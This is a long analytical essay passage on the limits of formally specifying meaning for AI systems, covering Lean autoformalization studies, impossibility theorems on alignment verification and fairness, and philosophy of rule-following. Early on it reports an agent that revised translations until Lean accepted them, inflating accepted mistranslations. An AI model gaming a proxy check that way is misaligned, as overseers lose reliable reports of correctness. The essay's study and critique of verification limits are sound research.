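A Lean check rules out a sign error that breaks a proof, but the formal statement may still differ from the one a mathematician had in mind. A dispute over an earlier OpenAI result is an example. In September the company announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, as reported in Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, its model took about 88 hours to find the solution and 17 more to formalise and verify it. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge then compared the Lean code with the written paper. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), the team's report, finds that the paper's Lemma 8.6 claims more than the code proves, so the code does not guarantee that the written proof is correct.

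Hansen nevertheless thinks the code probably contains a solution, though a different one from the paper's. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. If so, the theorem probably holds. Someone still has to read the final statement and the definitions it uses, but a reader who understands those can trust a theorem proved in Lean, because Lean's kernel checks the proof.

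In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) measured how often this last step goes wrong. They asked AI systems to translate 227 statements from four university textbooks into Lean, without proving them. A translation passed if Lean accepted it as well formed and two language models each gave it at least nine out of ten for keeping the meaning. This method agreed with the majority of three human reviewers on 54 of 59 randomly chosen cases.

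One of the systems was an agent that could read Lean's error messages and try again. Lean accepted its code for 87.2 per cent of the statements, but only 57.7 per cent also passed on meaning. Human reviewers confirmed that most of the difference, 23.8 of the 29.5 points, came from real translation errors. One statement said that a non-empty set of matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. In the textbook, the matrices were implicitly invertible. Lean's standard library defines an "inverse" for every matrix, using the zero matrix when there is no true inverse. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets every condition in the agent's version but does not contain the identity, so the agent had turned a true statement into a false one that Lean still accepted.

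Lean's error messages led to more correct translations, but also to more mistranslations that Lean accepted. Without any tools, the same underlying model wrote code that Lean accepted for 54 statements, of which 45 kept the meaning. With the error messages, Lean accepted 203, of which 127 kept the meaning, so the number of accepted mistranslations rose from 9 to 76. The agent was revising its work until Lean accepted it, and acceptance is only a proxy for a correct translation.

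Newer models do much better. GPT-5.2, one of the original judges, accepted 83 per cent of the translations from each of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which had one attempt and no tools. It accepted 21 per cent of its own translations made under the same conditions. A review classed only 4 of the newer models' 54 rejected translations as real errors. These results call for some caution because Opus 5.5 carried out the first stage of the review, nobody reviewed the accepted translations, and both newer models may have seen the textbooks in training.

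Part of the remaining gap is therefore probably the judge's fault. Zhang and colleagues give a formula for this. If a system mistranslates a share *e* of the statements, and the judge accepts a share *m* of bad translations and rejects a share *f* of good ones, then the share of rejections that are real errors is

e(1 − m) / (e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f)

Suppose the judge wrongly rejects 10 per cent of good translations and wrongly accepts 10 per cent of bad ones. If the system mistranslates 30 per cent of statements, about 79 per cent of the judge's rejections are correct. If the system mistranslates only 1 per cent, a thousand translations include ten bad ones, of which the judge rejects nine, and 990 good ones, of which it rejects 99, so only about 8 per cent of its rejections are correct. A limit can therefore seem to persist because the people or models measuring it have not improved as fast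 as the system.

Reviewers sometimes disagree about what counts as keeping the meaning. One of the three human reviewers gave the faulty matrix statement full marks. Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026) handle this in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* by judging translations phrase by phrase and stating the context and, where needed, the assumptions that fix one interpretation. So even in mathematics, the question of whether a definition is faithful may have no answer until someone says which reading they intended.

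Mathematics is also an unusually favourable case, because mathematicians had already defined most of the textbook terms exactly. A model could just as easily turn a tenancy agreement's 24-hour notice rule into working code. But the rule may leave open whether the 24 hours start when the agent sends the notice or when the tenant receives it, and the code would run with either reading.

### Have limits always moved?

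| Case | Why it looked like a limit | What happened | What moved | What did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation (Bar-Hillel, 1960) | Translators need world knowledge, and nobody could write it all down | Language models learned from text which meaning fits | Demonstrated competence | No one wrote the encyclopedia |
| Everyday intelligence (Dreyfus, 1965 and 1972) | Rules cannot capture what is relevant | Search won at chess, and later systems learned from examples | Demonstrated competence | No one wrote rules of relevance |
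| Tacit skill (Autor, 2014) | Programmers need a procedure that skilled people cannot state | AlphaGo learned from games | Demonstrated competence and a learned model | People still cannot state the procedure |
| Winograd schemas (2010) | Choosing the right noun seemed to need common sense | Accuracy reached 90.1 per cent in 2019 | Demonstrated competence on the test | Success did not establish common sense |
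| Mathematics into Lean (2026) | Lean cannot check whether a statement says what its author meant | Newer models mistranslate much less often, as far as Zhang and colleagues could tell | Explicit definition | Someone must still compare the statement with the intended meaning |

The cases in the table are famous largely because the limits moved, so the table is weaker evidence than it looks that limits always move. People enjoy retelling confident predictions that failed, and nobody keeps a register of the limits that still hold. Some limits are proved theorems, such as Church and Turing's result that first-order logic is undecidable, and more computing power will not change them.

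The cases are also not independent. Most of these limits moved because researchers trained large neural networks on large amounts of data. Five successes for one method give only slightly more reason than a single success would to expect that some future method will remove the next obstacle.

Optimists made bad forecasts too. When Bar-Hillel wrote in 1960, a group at Georgetown University was claiming that fully automatic, high-quality translation from Russian would soon be possible. It took about another fifty years, even by a generous standard of quality. A company that needs its repairs agent to work this year gains little from hearing that a limit is temporary if it may last that long.

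Almost all of the movement was in what systems can do. This refutes the common argument that machines cannot do a task because nobody can write down the rules for it. That argument failed for translation and Go, so anyone who still relies on it needs a reason to think it will work better for another task. However, the same history gives little reason to expect explicit definitions of everyday concepts, since nobody produced them in any of the first four cases.

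The older cases also had answers that people already agreed on. Every reader puts the toy box in the playpen, and a game of Go has a winner. Sentences that could not be made to sound natural were left out of the Winograd schemas. Even so, a few of the schemas depended on local custom. In one, Bob has paid for Charlie's college education, Charlie acts as though it never happened, and the reader has to decide who is "ungrateful". Kocijan and colleagues note that this example might not work as well in a culture where college is nearly free.

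The record gives good reason to expect that the repairs agent will learn to recognise most emergencies, because managers and tenants usually agree that a flooded kitchen is one. But none of these successes came from settling a disagreement like the one over six visits in a month, so the record gives no reason to expect the same for that dispute.

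## Do impossibility theorems show that some meanings can never be formalised?

Bar-Hillel's prediction about translation failed, but a proved theorem does not become false when computers improve. Several writers on AI alignment have therefore looked to mathematics for permanent limits. Mathematicians can only prove things about exactly stated objects, so anyone who wants a theorem about harm or fairness must first replace it with something exact. What the theorem rules out depends on the replacement. It may be impossible to check every program against a definition, to meet several definitions at once, or to infer what people want from what they do. These limits are all different from being unable to say what a word means.

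### Checking programs against a definition

The most often cited theorems go back to the *halting problem*. Some programs finish and others run for ever, and Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can tell, for every program and every input, which will happen. In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended this result to any property that some programs have and others lack, provided it depends only on a program's outputs and not on how its code is written. No procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has such a property.

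*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies this reasoning to a hypothetical machine far more intelligent than any human. For any program and input, one can write a second program that runs the first on that input and then harms people. The second program does harm if and only if the first finishes. A checker that could always tell harmful programs from harmless ones would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

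This proof does not depend on harm being vague. It assumes that the machine's language contains an explicit operation, HarmHumans(), and that someone has already written perfectly reliable control strategies in a precise programming language. If the second program printed the letter Q instead of harming anyone, the same argument would show that no checker can always tell which programs print a Q.

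*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) makes the same assumption openly. It defines an alignment property as any set of some, but not all, of the functions that programs can compute. Choosing the right set is the specification problem, and the definition assumes that choice has already been made.

We can learn little about meaning from these results, as the company's minimum notice period shows. "Never announce a visit less than 24 hours ahead" is exact once someone has decided when the 24 hours start. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can sort all possible booking programs into those that obey the rule and those that break it. But someone can still write a particular program that provably obeys a particular rule. The company doesn't need to sort all possible programs, because it can put a few lines of code between the agent and the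 outgoing post to compare two times and block any announcement that comes too late.

Alfonseca and colleagues accept that engineers can verify restricted classes of programs, such as those for train scheduling, but they think such restrictions would make a superintelligent machine useless for the problems people want it to solve. They also allow for approximate checks, whose error rate may be very small but never zero. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, points out that their argument does not rule out practical work on safety. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) claims that its impossibility results still hold when people accept a small margin of error. Even if that is right, counting a checker's errors requires knowing the correct answers.

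Agarwal (2026), in *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification*, argues that a procedure for certifying alignment can have any two of three desirable properties but not all three. The properties are soundness (it never passes a misaligned system), generality (it covers every possible input and passes every aligned system) and tractability (it finishes in a reasonable time). An exhaustive check can be sound and general but may take exponentially long. A check over a limited range of inputs can be sound and tractable but certifies nothing outside that range. Scoring every system with a proxy is general and tractable but sometimes passes misaligned systems.

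The paper's introduction makes a much larger claim, that there is no formal target for alignment at all and that this is "a structural feature of the problem". But the argument for the three-way conflict assumes that someone has a well-defined function that scores how aligned a system is, so the theorem does not support that claim. Großmann cites both Agarwal and Alfonseca's team, but uses their results only after granting that somebody may have specified a target. He also notes that such computational limits concern the worst case, so a particular system or property may still be easy to check.

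A later version of Agarwal's paper tests the conflict on a network with 32 internal units. The network's output was supposed to be at least 0.5 whenever both inputs lay between 0.5 and 1. A quick, sound method certified up to 49 per cent of that region and was inconclusive on larger parts. Agarwal calls this empirical confirmation, but the network is so small that a slower method could settle the question almost immediately. Its 32 units divide the plane into at most 529 pieces, and the output is linear on each piece. The experiment mainly shows how conservative one quick method is, and the property it tests can be stated in one line.

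The halting problem shows that a property can be fully defined and still be undecidable. "This program eventually stops" is a complete explicit definition, yet no system, however well trained, can apply it correctly to every program. This is a limit in principle on demonstrated competence, not on definition.

Some theorems do rule out definitions. In 1933 the logician Alfred Tarski proved that no formula in the language of arithmetic picks out exactly the true sentences of arithmetic. He could define those truths in a richer language, so the limit depends on which terms the definition may use. To prove something comparable about "reasonable", a mathematician would have to specify which terms a definition may use and exactly what conditions it must meet.

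### Conditions that cannot all hold at once

Suppose three tenants share a boiler, and the company wants to send the plumber at the time the tenants prefer as a group. The first tenant prefers morning, then afternoon, then evening. The second prefers afternoon, then evening, then morning. The third prefers evening, then morning, then afternoon. Two of the three prefer morning to afternoon, two prefer afternoon to evening, and two prefer evening to morning, so whichever time the company picks, a majority would prefer another.

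The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the problem extends beyond majority voting. He showed that no method can turn every possible set of individual rankings of three or more options into a single group ranking while meeting three conditions. If everyone ranks one option above another, the group must too. The group's ordering of two options must depend only on how people order those two, and no single person's ranking may always prevail.

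Arrow could prove this only because each condition is exact. The company can make "what the tenants want" exact if it gives up one of the conditions. If it awards two points for a first choice and one for a second, it will always get a ranking (possibly with ties), but the order of morning and evening may then depend on where people put the afternoon. It could also ask how much each tenant minds each slot, which Arrow's framework leaves out. The conflict does not arise if each tenant has a favourite hour and likes other times less the further they are from it, because majority voting among an odd number of tenants then gives a consistent ranking.

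The same conflict can arise in training. Großmann reports a 2024 result by Ge and colleagues that standard methods for combining people's preferences into a reward function can violate basic consistency conditions. Developers who use such a method have picked one version of "what people prefer" over others, perhaps without noticing.

The best-known conflict of this kind in machine learning concerns the word "fair". COMPAS is a score that some American courts used to estimate how likely a defendant was to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, COMPAS had rated Black people as higher risk almost twice as often as white people. Its maker, Northpointe, replied that a high score was about equally likely to be right for either group. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 that both claims could be true, and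 that some disparity of this kind was unavoidable.

Her argument uses four quantities, which are easier to follow with the repairs agent. Suppose the agent flags some tenants' messages as emergencies, which means that a plumber may enter without notice. For any group of tenants:

- *p*, the *base rate*, is the share of reports that are real emergencies.
- *PPV*, the *positive predictive value*, is the share of flagged reports that are real emergencies.
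- *FNR*, the *false negative rate*, is the share of real emergencies that the agent misses.
- *FPR*, the *false positive rate*, is the share of other reports that the agent wrongly flags.

The agent correctly flags a share p × (1 − FNR) of all reports. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so multiplying the two gives the wrong flags as a share of all reports. Dividing by 1 − p, the share of reports that are not emergencies, gives the false positive rate:

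FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

The formula contains no assumption about how the agent works. Once p, PPV and FNR have values, arithmetic fixes the last quantity. Suppose the company has an old block where half of the reports are emergencies and a new block where a fifth are, and the agent has a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in both. With 100 reports from each block, the counts are:

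| | Old block | New block |
|---|---|---|
| Real emergencies | 50 | 20 |
| Emergencies flagged | 40 | 16 |
| Emergencies missed | 10 (20%) | 4 (20%) |
| Other reports | 50 | 80 |
| Other reports wrongly flagged | 10 (20%) | 4 (5%) |
| Share of flags that are right | 80% | 80% |

A flagged report is equally likely to be a real emergency in both blocks, and the agent misses the same share of emergencies in each. But a tenant who reports a dripping tap is four times as likely to have a plumber walk in unannounced in the old block as in the new one.

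The company can equalise that rate only by giving up something else. To bring the old block's rate down to 5 per cent while keeping 80 per cent of its flags correct, the agent would have to miss 80 per cent of the emergencies there. If the company instead let the new block's rate rise to 20 per cent, and the agent caught as many emergencies as before, only half of the flags there would be correct. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a closely related result at about the same time as Chouldechova. In both results, the conflict disappears if the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect.

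Better prediction therefore removes much of the harm, even though the theorem still holds. If 99 per cent of the agent's flags were right and it missed only 1 per cent of emergencies, the false positive rates would be 1 per cent and 0.25 per cent. The ratio would still be four to one, but the gap would shrink from 15 percentage points to less than one. A company with a poor predictor should probably improve it before concluding that fairness is impossible.

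So the word "fair" covers several exact concepts, and mathematicians formalised each of them before proving that they conflict. If "fair", properly understood, requires all of them together, that combination is exact too. The company would then know precisely what fairness meant, and also that no imperfect agent could achieve it in two blocks with different base rates. The theorem doesn't determine which concept the company should adopt, and that choice may be hard for other reasons, for example if the competing values have no common measure.

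### Inferring what people want from what they do

The scorer for boiler notices learned from the staff's choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examine how much of what people want can be inferred from their choices. They make the task as easy as they can by assuming an observer who already knows exactly what a person would do in every situation. The observer then tries to separate the *reward function*, which measures how much the person wants each outcome, from the *planner*, which turns those wants into actions and contains all the person's mistakes and biases.

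A tenant who always asks for afternoon visits may like afternoons and choose accordingly. She may instead hate them and reliably choose what she hates, or she may have no preference and ask out of habit. All three explanations fit everything she will ever do, so more observation cannot rule any of them out. The general proof takes one line. For any set of wants, one can imagine a planner that ignores them and produces exactly the observed behaviour.

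Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists often do when several fit equally well, doesn't help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the wants and the planner. The habit explanation is about as short as any explanation can be, since it contains little besides the behaviour. The explanation in which the tenant hates afternoons is about as short as the sensible one, because it only reverses the sign of her wants and reverses her planning to match.

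Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a realistic account of a person is longer than the empty ones. In one experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods shifted with the last digits of their social security numbers. A realistic account would have to include the size of that effect and the reason it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. They offer this argument as a conjecture, without proof. Their formal results also assume a "reasonable" programming language, since a contrived one could give any chosen explanation a very short description.

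Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to David Hume's argument that no statement about what is implies what ought to be, which is close to Spizzirri's first reason for distrusting specifications. But the fairly modest assumption that people usually choose what they want removes the strangest explanations. Under that assumption, the tenant probably doesn't hate afternoons. The Bradley–Terry formula already contains a similar assumption, that people tend to pick the option with the higher score and do so more reliably as the gap grows. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative* because they concern what counts as roughly sensible behaviour and cannot come from observing behaviour alone.

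The Bradley–Terry assumption is too simple, since people also make the same mistake repeatedly. Suppose a tenant keeps booking the plumber for Tuesdays, forgetting that she works then. A model that treats mistakes as random would infer that she wants the plumber to come while she is out.

Looking at how a person reaches a decision may also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker with a very strong hand and calling Bob's bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that he is unlikely to beat her. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have guessed from his confident manner that he holds the only hand that beats hers. The two wants are opposites in this situation, but they lead to the same action. Someone who could read Alice's decision procedure would see whether she was estimating from the cards or from Bob's manner. To do that, they would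 have to know which part of the procedure stands for the cards, and the parts of a brain aren't labelled.

People judge each other's wants every day, and their judgements often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions they did not get from observation. If so, the theorem sets a principled limit on inferring wants from behaviour without assumptions, but it does not show how well a machine could infer them with the assumptions that people use.

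The theorem still applies when the data include written statements, since writing is behaviour too. The tenant's letter saying that she likes afternoons is evidence only if she usually means what she writes. Developers can supply that assumption by training a model to treat such letters as mostly sincere, and the assumption will usually be right. The theorem matters more where people disagree about what counts as a mistake or a free choice. A night worker who never complains about morning visits may be content, or may have given up on complaining. Ten more years of records without a complaint would fit either explanation, but one conversation with him might settle it.

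### Is harm too external to specify?

*What is Harm?* (Young, 2025) claims to prove that nobody can completely specify harm for any system "where harm is defined external to its specifications". If the proof worked, it would establish a limit in principle on specifying one of the most important words in AI safety.

The argument uses *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an event whose outcome is certain has an entropy of 0. Let O be the true answer to whether a randomly chosen case is harmful, and let I be what the specification says about that case. Their *mutual information* is the amount by which knowing I reduces the uncertainty about O:

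I(O; I) = H(O) − H(O | I)

Here H(O) is the uncertainty about harm before we know the specification, and H(O | I) is the uncertainty that remains once we do. According to Young's theorem, I(O; I) is always less than H(O), so some uncertainty remains.

The proof sketch has two steps. First, harm contains information that the specification lacks, because harm is external to the specification. Second, a perfect specification would contain all of that information, which contradicts the first step.

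The error is in the first step. If you toss a fair coin and write the result on a piece of paper, the coin is external to the paper, and the paper has no effect on how the coin lands. Yet anyone who reads the paper knows the result, so H(O | I) is 0 and the mutual information is 1 bit, which equals H(O). Mutual information cannot exceed the entropy, but the two are equal whenever the specification's answer determines the true one, even if the true answer is external to the specification. Young writes the weaker inequality, with "less than or equal to", when explaining how to test the claim.

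Young could reply that "external" means containing information that the specification lacks. The theorem would then be true by definition, but somebody would still have to show that harm is external in that sense. Young also compares a specification to a map, which cannot contain everything about its territory. But a specification of harm only has to give the right answer to one question about each case, which doesn't require it to contain everything about the world. Similarly, an incomplete map of London can still show correctly which streets lie north of the river.

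A supporting argument in the paper has the same gap. The paper starts from *semantic entropy*, the spread of meanings that people attach to a word such as "harm", and infers that the entropy of harm itself is above zero. It then concludes that no specification can capture harm completely. But the coin's entropy is also above zero, and the paper captured the coin's result completely.

Young also proposes the ratio I(O; I)/H(O) as a measure of safety, with higher values meaning a better-aligned system. A specification that labelled every harmful visit harmless and every harmless visit harmful would score a perfect 1, because anyone who knew about the reversal could work out the truth from the labels. The ratio measures how informative a specification is, not whether a system that follows it will behave well.

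People can still measure disagreement about harm. Young suggests having people label 1,000 medical triage cases and using their disagreement to estimate H(O), but disagreement is a different quantity from the one in the theorem. If half of all visits were harmful and everyone agreed which half, H(O) would be 1 bit even though nobody disagreed. Disagreement about a particular visit can be measured by the entropy of a randomly chosen tenant's answer. This is about 0.47 bits if nine tenants in ten say the visit was harmful, and 1 bit if they split evenly.

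This does imply a limit. If tenants split evenly over whether six visits in a month are respectful, no specification based only on the visits can predict the next tenant's answer better than a coin toss. One that included the tenants' working hours might do better. A specification based only on the visits could still correctly predict that half the tenants would object.

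## Does good judgement always go beyond any set of rules?

An experienced housing manager can often tell at once that a visit would be a bad idea, and her colleagues will agree. If someone asks what rule she is following, she may offer one and then think of a case where it gives the wrong answer. Some philosophers have argued that this would happen with any rule she offered. Their arguments don't depend on people disagreeing or on a theorem. If they are right, explicit definition has a principled limit, but it is less clear that the limit extends to learned models or to competent behaviour.

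### Many rules fit the same examples

Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) discusses how a pupil learns to continue a series of numbers from its first few terms. Those terms fit many continuations. If the teacher adds a rule in words, the pupil has to interpret the words, and any further rule for interpreting them would also need interpreting. Wittgenstein states the paradox: "every course of action can be made out to accord with the rule".

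The philosopher Saul Kripke gave the paradox its best-known form in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57. You now work out 68 + 57 and get 125. A sceptic tells you that the answer should be 5, because by "plus" you have always meant *quus*:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
x quus y = 5, otherwise

All your past sums fit both rules. For example, 20 plus 30 and 20 quus 30 are both 50. Replacing 57 with any larger number gives another rule that fits, so infinitely many rules fit everything you have done.

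You might reply that you learned to add two numbers by putting two heaps of marbles together and counting the result. But the sceptic can raise the same doubt about "count", and suggest that you meant something that differs from counting only when one of the heaps has 57 marbles or more. You might also reply that you would have answered 125 if anyone had asked. Kripke objects that some numbers are too long for anyone to add in a lifetime, so there is no answer you would have given. People are also disposed to make mistakes. A man who regularly forgets to carry is adding badly, and what he would answer does not determine what he ought to answer.

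A calculator doesn't settle which function a rule specifies. Wittgenstein observed that we talk as if a machine's future movements were already inside it, and forget that its parts may bend, break off or melt. To call one of the calculator's answers a malfunction, we must already know which function it was supposed to compute.

The repairs agent faces a similar problem whenever it learns from examples. Suppose the managers have approved a thousand bookings, all in blocks of forty flats or fewer. Their decisions fit the rule "give 24 hours' notice". They also fit "give 24 hours' notice, except in blocks of more than forty flats, where no notice is needed". Twenty new bookings can be approved or refused in 2^20, or 1,048,576, different combinations, all consistent with the thousand past decisions. A learner therefore needs some tendency to prefer certain answers, and that tendency cannot come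 entirely from the examples.

But people learn from limited examples too. Wittgenstein describes teaching someone a word through examples and practice, and writes, "I do not communicate less to him than I know myself." If the argument ruled out a machine learning "reasonable notice" from examples, it would also rule out a housing manager learning it that way.

Kripke concludes that no fact about a person makes it true that she means plus. Other people are still justified in saying that she does if her answers agree with theirs often enough. Few commentators think Wittgenstein held this view, and Kripke himself was unsure whether Wittgenstein would have accepted it. Wittgenstein says the paradox rests on a misunderstanding, since "there is a way of grasping a rule which is not an interpretation". People follow a signpost because they have learned to respond to signposts and there is a custom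 of using them. If someone keeps asking them to justify how they follow it, they eventually run out of reasons and can only say that this is what they do.

On both views, much depends on whether learners apply a rule to new cases in the same way as everyone else. People have similar bodies, interests and upbringings, which probably helps to explain why children don't learn quus by mistake. Neural networks have different tendencies, and the classifier that recognised horses by a watermark had learned a rule that fitted every picture it was shown. Developers can test for such rules with new cases, and more varied training examples often help. The rule-following argument is therefore a reason to test an agent on cases unlike those it learned from, but not a reason to expect a permanent limit that applies to machines and not to people.

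### Cases nobody foresaw

Waismann's idea of open texture concerns cases that have no agreed answer yet, unlike 68 + 57, which everyone agrees is 125. He distinguished open texture from vagueness. As *Open Texture and Analyticity* explains, people can make a vague word like "tall" more exact by agreeing that a man is tall if he measures at least 1.835 metres. For "gold", which already seems exact, Waismann imagined a substance that passed every chemical test for gold but gave off a new sort of radiation. He thought no definition could exclude every such doubt in advance.

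Many philosophers reply that "gold" refers to whatever has the same underlying nature as the familiar samples, so scientists could discover whether the new substance was gold. This reply is less promising for words that don't name natural substances. For most of history, the woman who produced the egg also carried the child. Once medicine separated the two roles, earlier uses of "mother" did not determine which woman was the real one. People could coin terms such as "gestational mother" for the new cases, which was a decision about language, not a discovery.

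*Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* criticises Waismann for not properly separating questions of meaning from questions of knowledge. This distinction is close to the one between a principled and a temporary limit. If a tenant reports a leak without mentioning that it is next to the fuse box, the agent lacks a fact and can ask for it. But if the company starts inspecting leaks by flying a small drone through an open window, there might be no answer to whether it has "entered" the flat, even if the agent knows everything about the drone.

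The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied open texture to law in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). His example is a rule that forbids vehicles in a park. The rule plainly covers cars and buses, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles and roller skates. Courts have general principles for interpreting rules, but Hart pointed out that these principles also use general words and need interpretation themselves, so they can reduce the uncertainty but not remove it.

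Hart also argued that lawmakers should not even want a rule that settled every case in advance, because they cannot foresee every combination of facts and their own aims are partly unsettled. Suppose a child brings an electric toy car to a park that bans vehicles. The people who made the rule wanted peace and quiet, but they never considered whether to give up a little of it for the children's pleasure. When the case comes up, someone has to choose, and the choice makes the aim more definite. A rule that settled the case in advance would have fixed the answer before the lawmakers had considered the question.

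More data would help with the first problem, since an agent that has seen more kinds of leak will meet fewer surprises. It would not help with the second, because records of what people wanted can't contain a choice they have not made. A closed specification therefore has this limit in principle. The limit is much less serious for a specification people can extend, because someone can decide about the drone when the question comes up and add the answer. Bix (1991) reads Hart's case for leaving judges some discretion as mainly an argument about good policy, not about the nature of language. That seems right about the toy car, since a city could ban every object with a motor and accept the results.

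According to Hart, legal systems use different techniques for different kinds of conduct. Where one feature nearly always outweighs the rest, as with killing, they can use a rule with a few exceptions. Where having a fixed answer matters more than which answer it is, as with the side of the road to drive on, they can pick one. Where circumstances vary too much for a fixed rule, the legislature may set a standard such as a "safe system" of work and let a specialist body write the detailed rules for each industry. It may also require "reasonable care" and leave people to judge for themselves, subject to correction by a court, so they may learn only afterwards that they have broken the law. An agent that must give "reasonable notice" faces the same problem, but it may send the same sort of notice to three hundred flats before anyone corrects it.

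The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller thought that Hart had given too much weight to the wording of rules. In their 1958 debate he asked whether the park rule would stop people from setting up a working military truck on a pedestal as a war memorial. Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, reports that Fuller used the example to argue that a rule's language alone could never determine a legal outcome. But a truck is clearly a vehicle, so the wording does give a definite answer. The example works because hardly anyone would accept that answer, which shows that clear wording can still be wrong for the case.

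This matters for an agent that consults a manager only when a rule is unclear. Suppose the agent must always give tenants at least 24 hours' notice of a visit, and a tenant with a dripping tap asks whether the plumber next door can come over now. The visit would clearly break the rule, so the agent would refuse without asking the manager.

### Can a good person write down what she knows?

The philosopher John McDowell made a stronger claim in *Virtue and Reason* (1979). He held that a kind person is reliably sensitive to what situations require of her, and he compared this sensitivity to perception. He argued that however carefully she tried to write this sensitivity down as a set of rules, the rules would eventually give an answer that struck her as wrong, even though she had not changed her mind.

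McDowell uses an argument from Wittgenstein to answer the objection that a kind person who acts consistently and from knowledge must be following some rule, even if she can't state it. Even when people continue a series by adding 2, their agreement depends on shared ways of responding, so consistent behaviour does not have to rest on a rule that guarantees each step. This answers the objection but does not show that kindness has no code, because the argument applies equally to "add 2", which is a perfectly good code.

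McDowell also appeals to hard cases. *Virtue and reason III* (2019), a handout for an ethics course, describes arguments in which people run out of reasons and can only complain, "You just don't see it". If moral knowledge meant deducing answers from principles, a clever enough person could work out the answer, and the case would not be truly hard. So if some cases are truly hard, applying principles may be the wrong model. This is suggestive, but chess positions can defeat the best players even though the rules are exact, so a hard case need not be one that the rules fail to settle. That leaves McDowell's prediction that every code will fail somewhere. It fits most people's experience, but they have only experienced codes short enough for people to write and read.

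Jonathan Dancy, the leading defender of *moral particularism*, gives a reason to expect such failures. He holds that moral judgement does not depend on a suitable stock of principles. According to PhilPapers' *Moral Particularism*, his work is based on a *holistic* theory of reasons, on which a reason in one case may be no reason in another, or even a reason for the opposite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) gives the example of a funny remark, whose funniness may be a reason to make it at a party and a reason to keep quiet at another time. Similarly, the fact that a tenant will be at home usually counts in favour of visiting her, but it counts against the visit if she works nights and will be asleep.

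A rule can take such things into account, for instance by adding "if she is awake". Dancy could then describe a tenant who is awake but has just had bad news, and someone could add another exception. Holism leaves open whether this list of exceptions ever ends. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, holism is only the view that any reason could count differently in some possible case, so some reasons may still always count the same way in practice.

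Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, are prepared to accept that reasons vary in this way, but they think there must still be a pattern. People learn words like "right" from a limited number of examples, then apply them to new cases and mostly agree. If right acts had nothing in common that anyone could describe in non-moral terms, learners would have had nothing to pick up from the examples, and their later agreement would be a coincidence.

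A particularist can answer that cruel acts do share something, their cruelty, which only people who already understand cruelty can see. But people have to detect cruelty through ordinary things such as words, faces and injuries. If they detect it reliably, some pattern in those things must be guiding them. This seems a strong argument that a pattern exists, though it doesn't show that anyone could state it briefly.

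Most philosophers on both sides accept that two situations cannot differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. In theory, then, someone could list every possible situation in full non-moral detail and write the correct verdict beside each one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the two sides generally agree that such a list would not count as a set of moral principles, because it would be full of irrelevant detail and explain nothing.

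### What trained networks add to the argument

A trained neural network falls between that endless list and a usable principle. Its weights define an exact function. Printed at 3,000 numbers a page, a model with 27 billion weights would fill about nine million pages, and those pages would determine the score of every notice the model could read. But nobody could follow them, or argue with them as people argue with a clause in a contract. So Jackson, Pettit and Smith may be right that there is a pattern to learn, while McDowell is right that no one can write it down as a code that people could use. The limit would then apply to explicit definition, and a learned model or a competent agent could get past it.

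McDowell's claim is harder to defend if it covers formulas of every kind. A network that agreed with a kind person about every possible case would contain a formula for her judgements, however long. Nobody has shown that such a network exists, because the ethical questions that language models have answered well are mostly about cases that people can easily think of. McDowell's defenders could also say that the network would copy the judgements she makes when she is tired or irritable, and kindness is a standard that she sometimes fails to meet. Kripke made the same point about the man who forgets to carry when adding. Developers could remove many mistakes by collecting judgements from several people who had time to reflect, but someone would still have to decide which judgements were mistaken.

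The argument from learning also covers only cases in which people already agree, or would agree if they knew the facts. Zeifert's *Rethinking Hart* compares open texture with the psychologist Eleanor Rosch's prototype theory, which says that people classify things by their resemblance to typical examples rather than by definitions. Hart similarly treats an unclear legal case as a question of whether it is "sufficiently" like the plain case in "relevant" respects.

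A learned model can be very good at judging resemblance, but which resemblances are relevant depends on what the rule is for. The electric toy car has wheels and a motor, like a real car, but in size and danger it is closer to a doll's pram. If nobody has decided how much noise to accept for the sake of children's play, a network trained on past decisions will still produce an answer. That answer would come from the way the network generalises, and people might mistake it for something they had decided.

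### Five models reading the same rules

Some developers now train AI systems on written principles, so they need to know whether different readers apply the same words in the same way. In *constitutional AI*, a method introduced by the AI company Anthropic, a model judges possible responses against principles in plain English, and developers use its judgements for training. If those judgements vary with the model's interpretation of a principle, the training will vary too.

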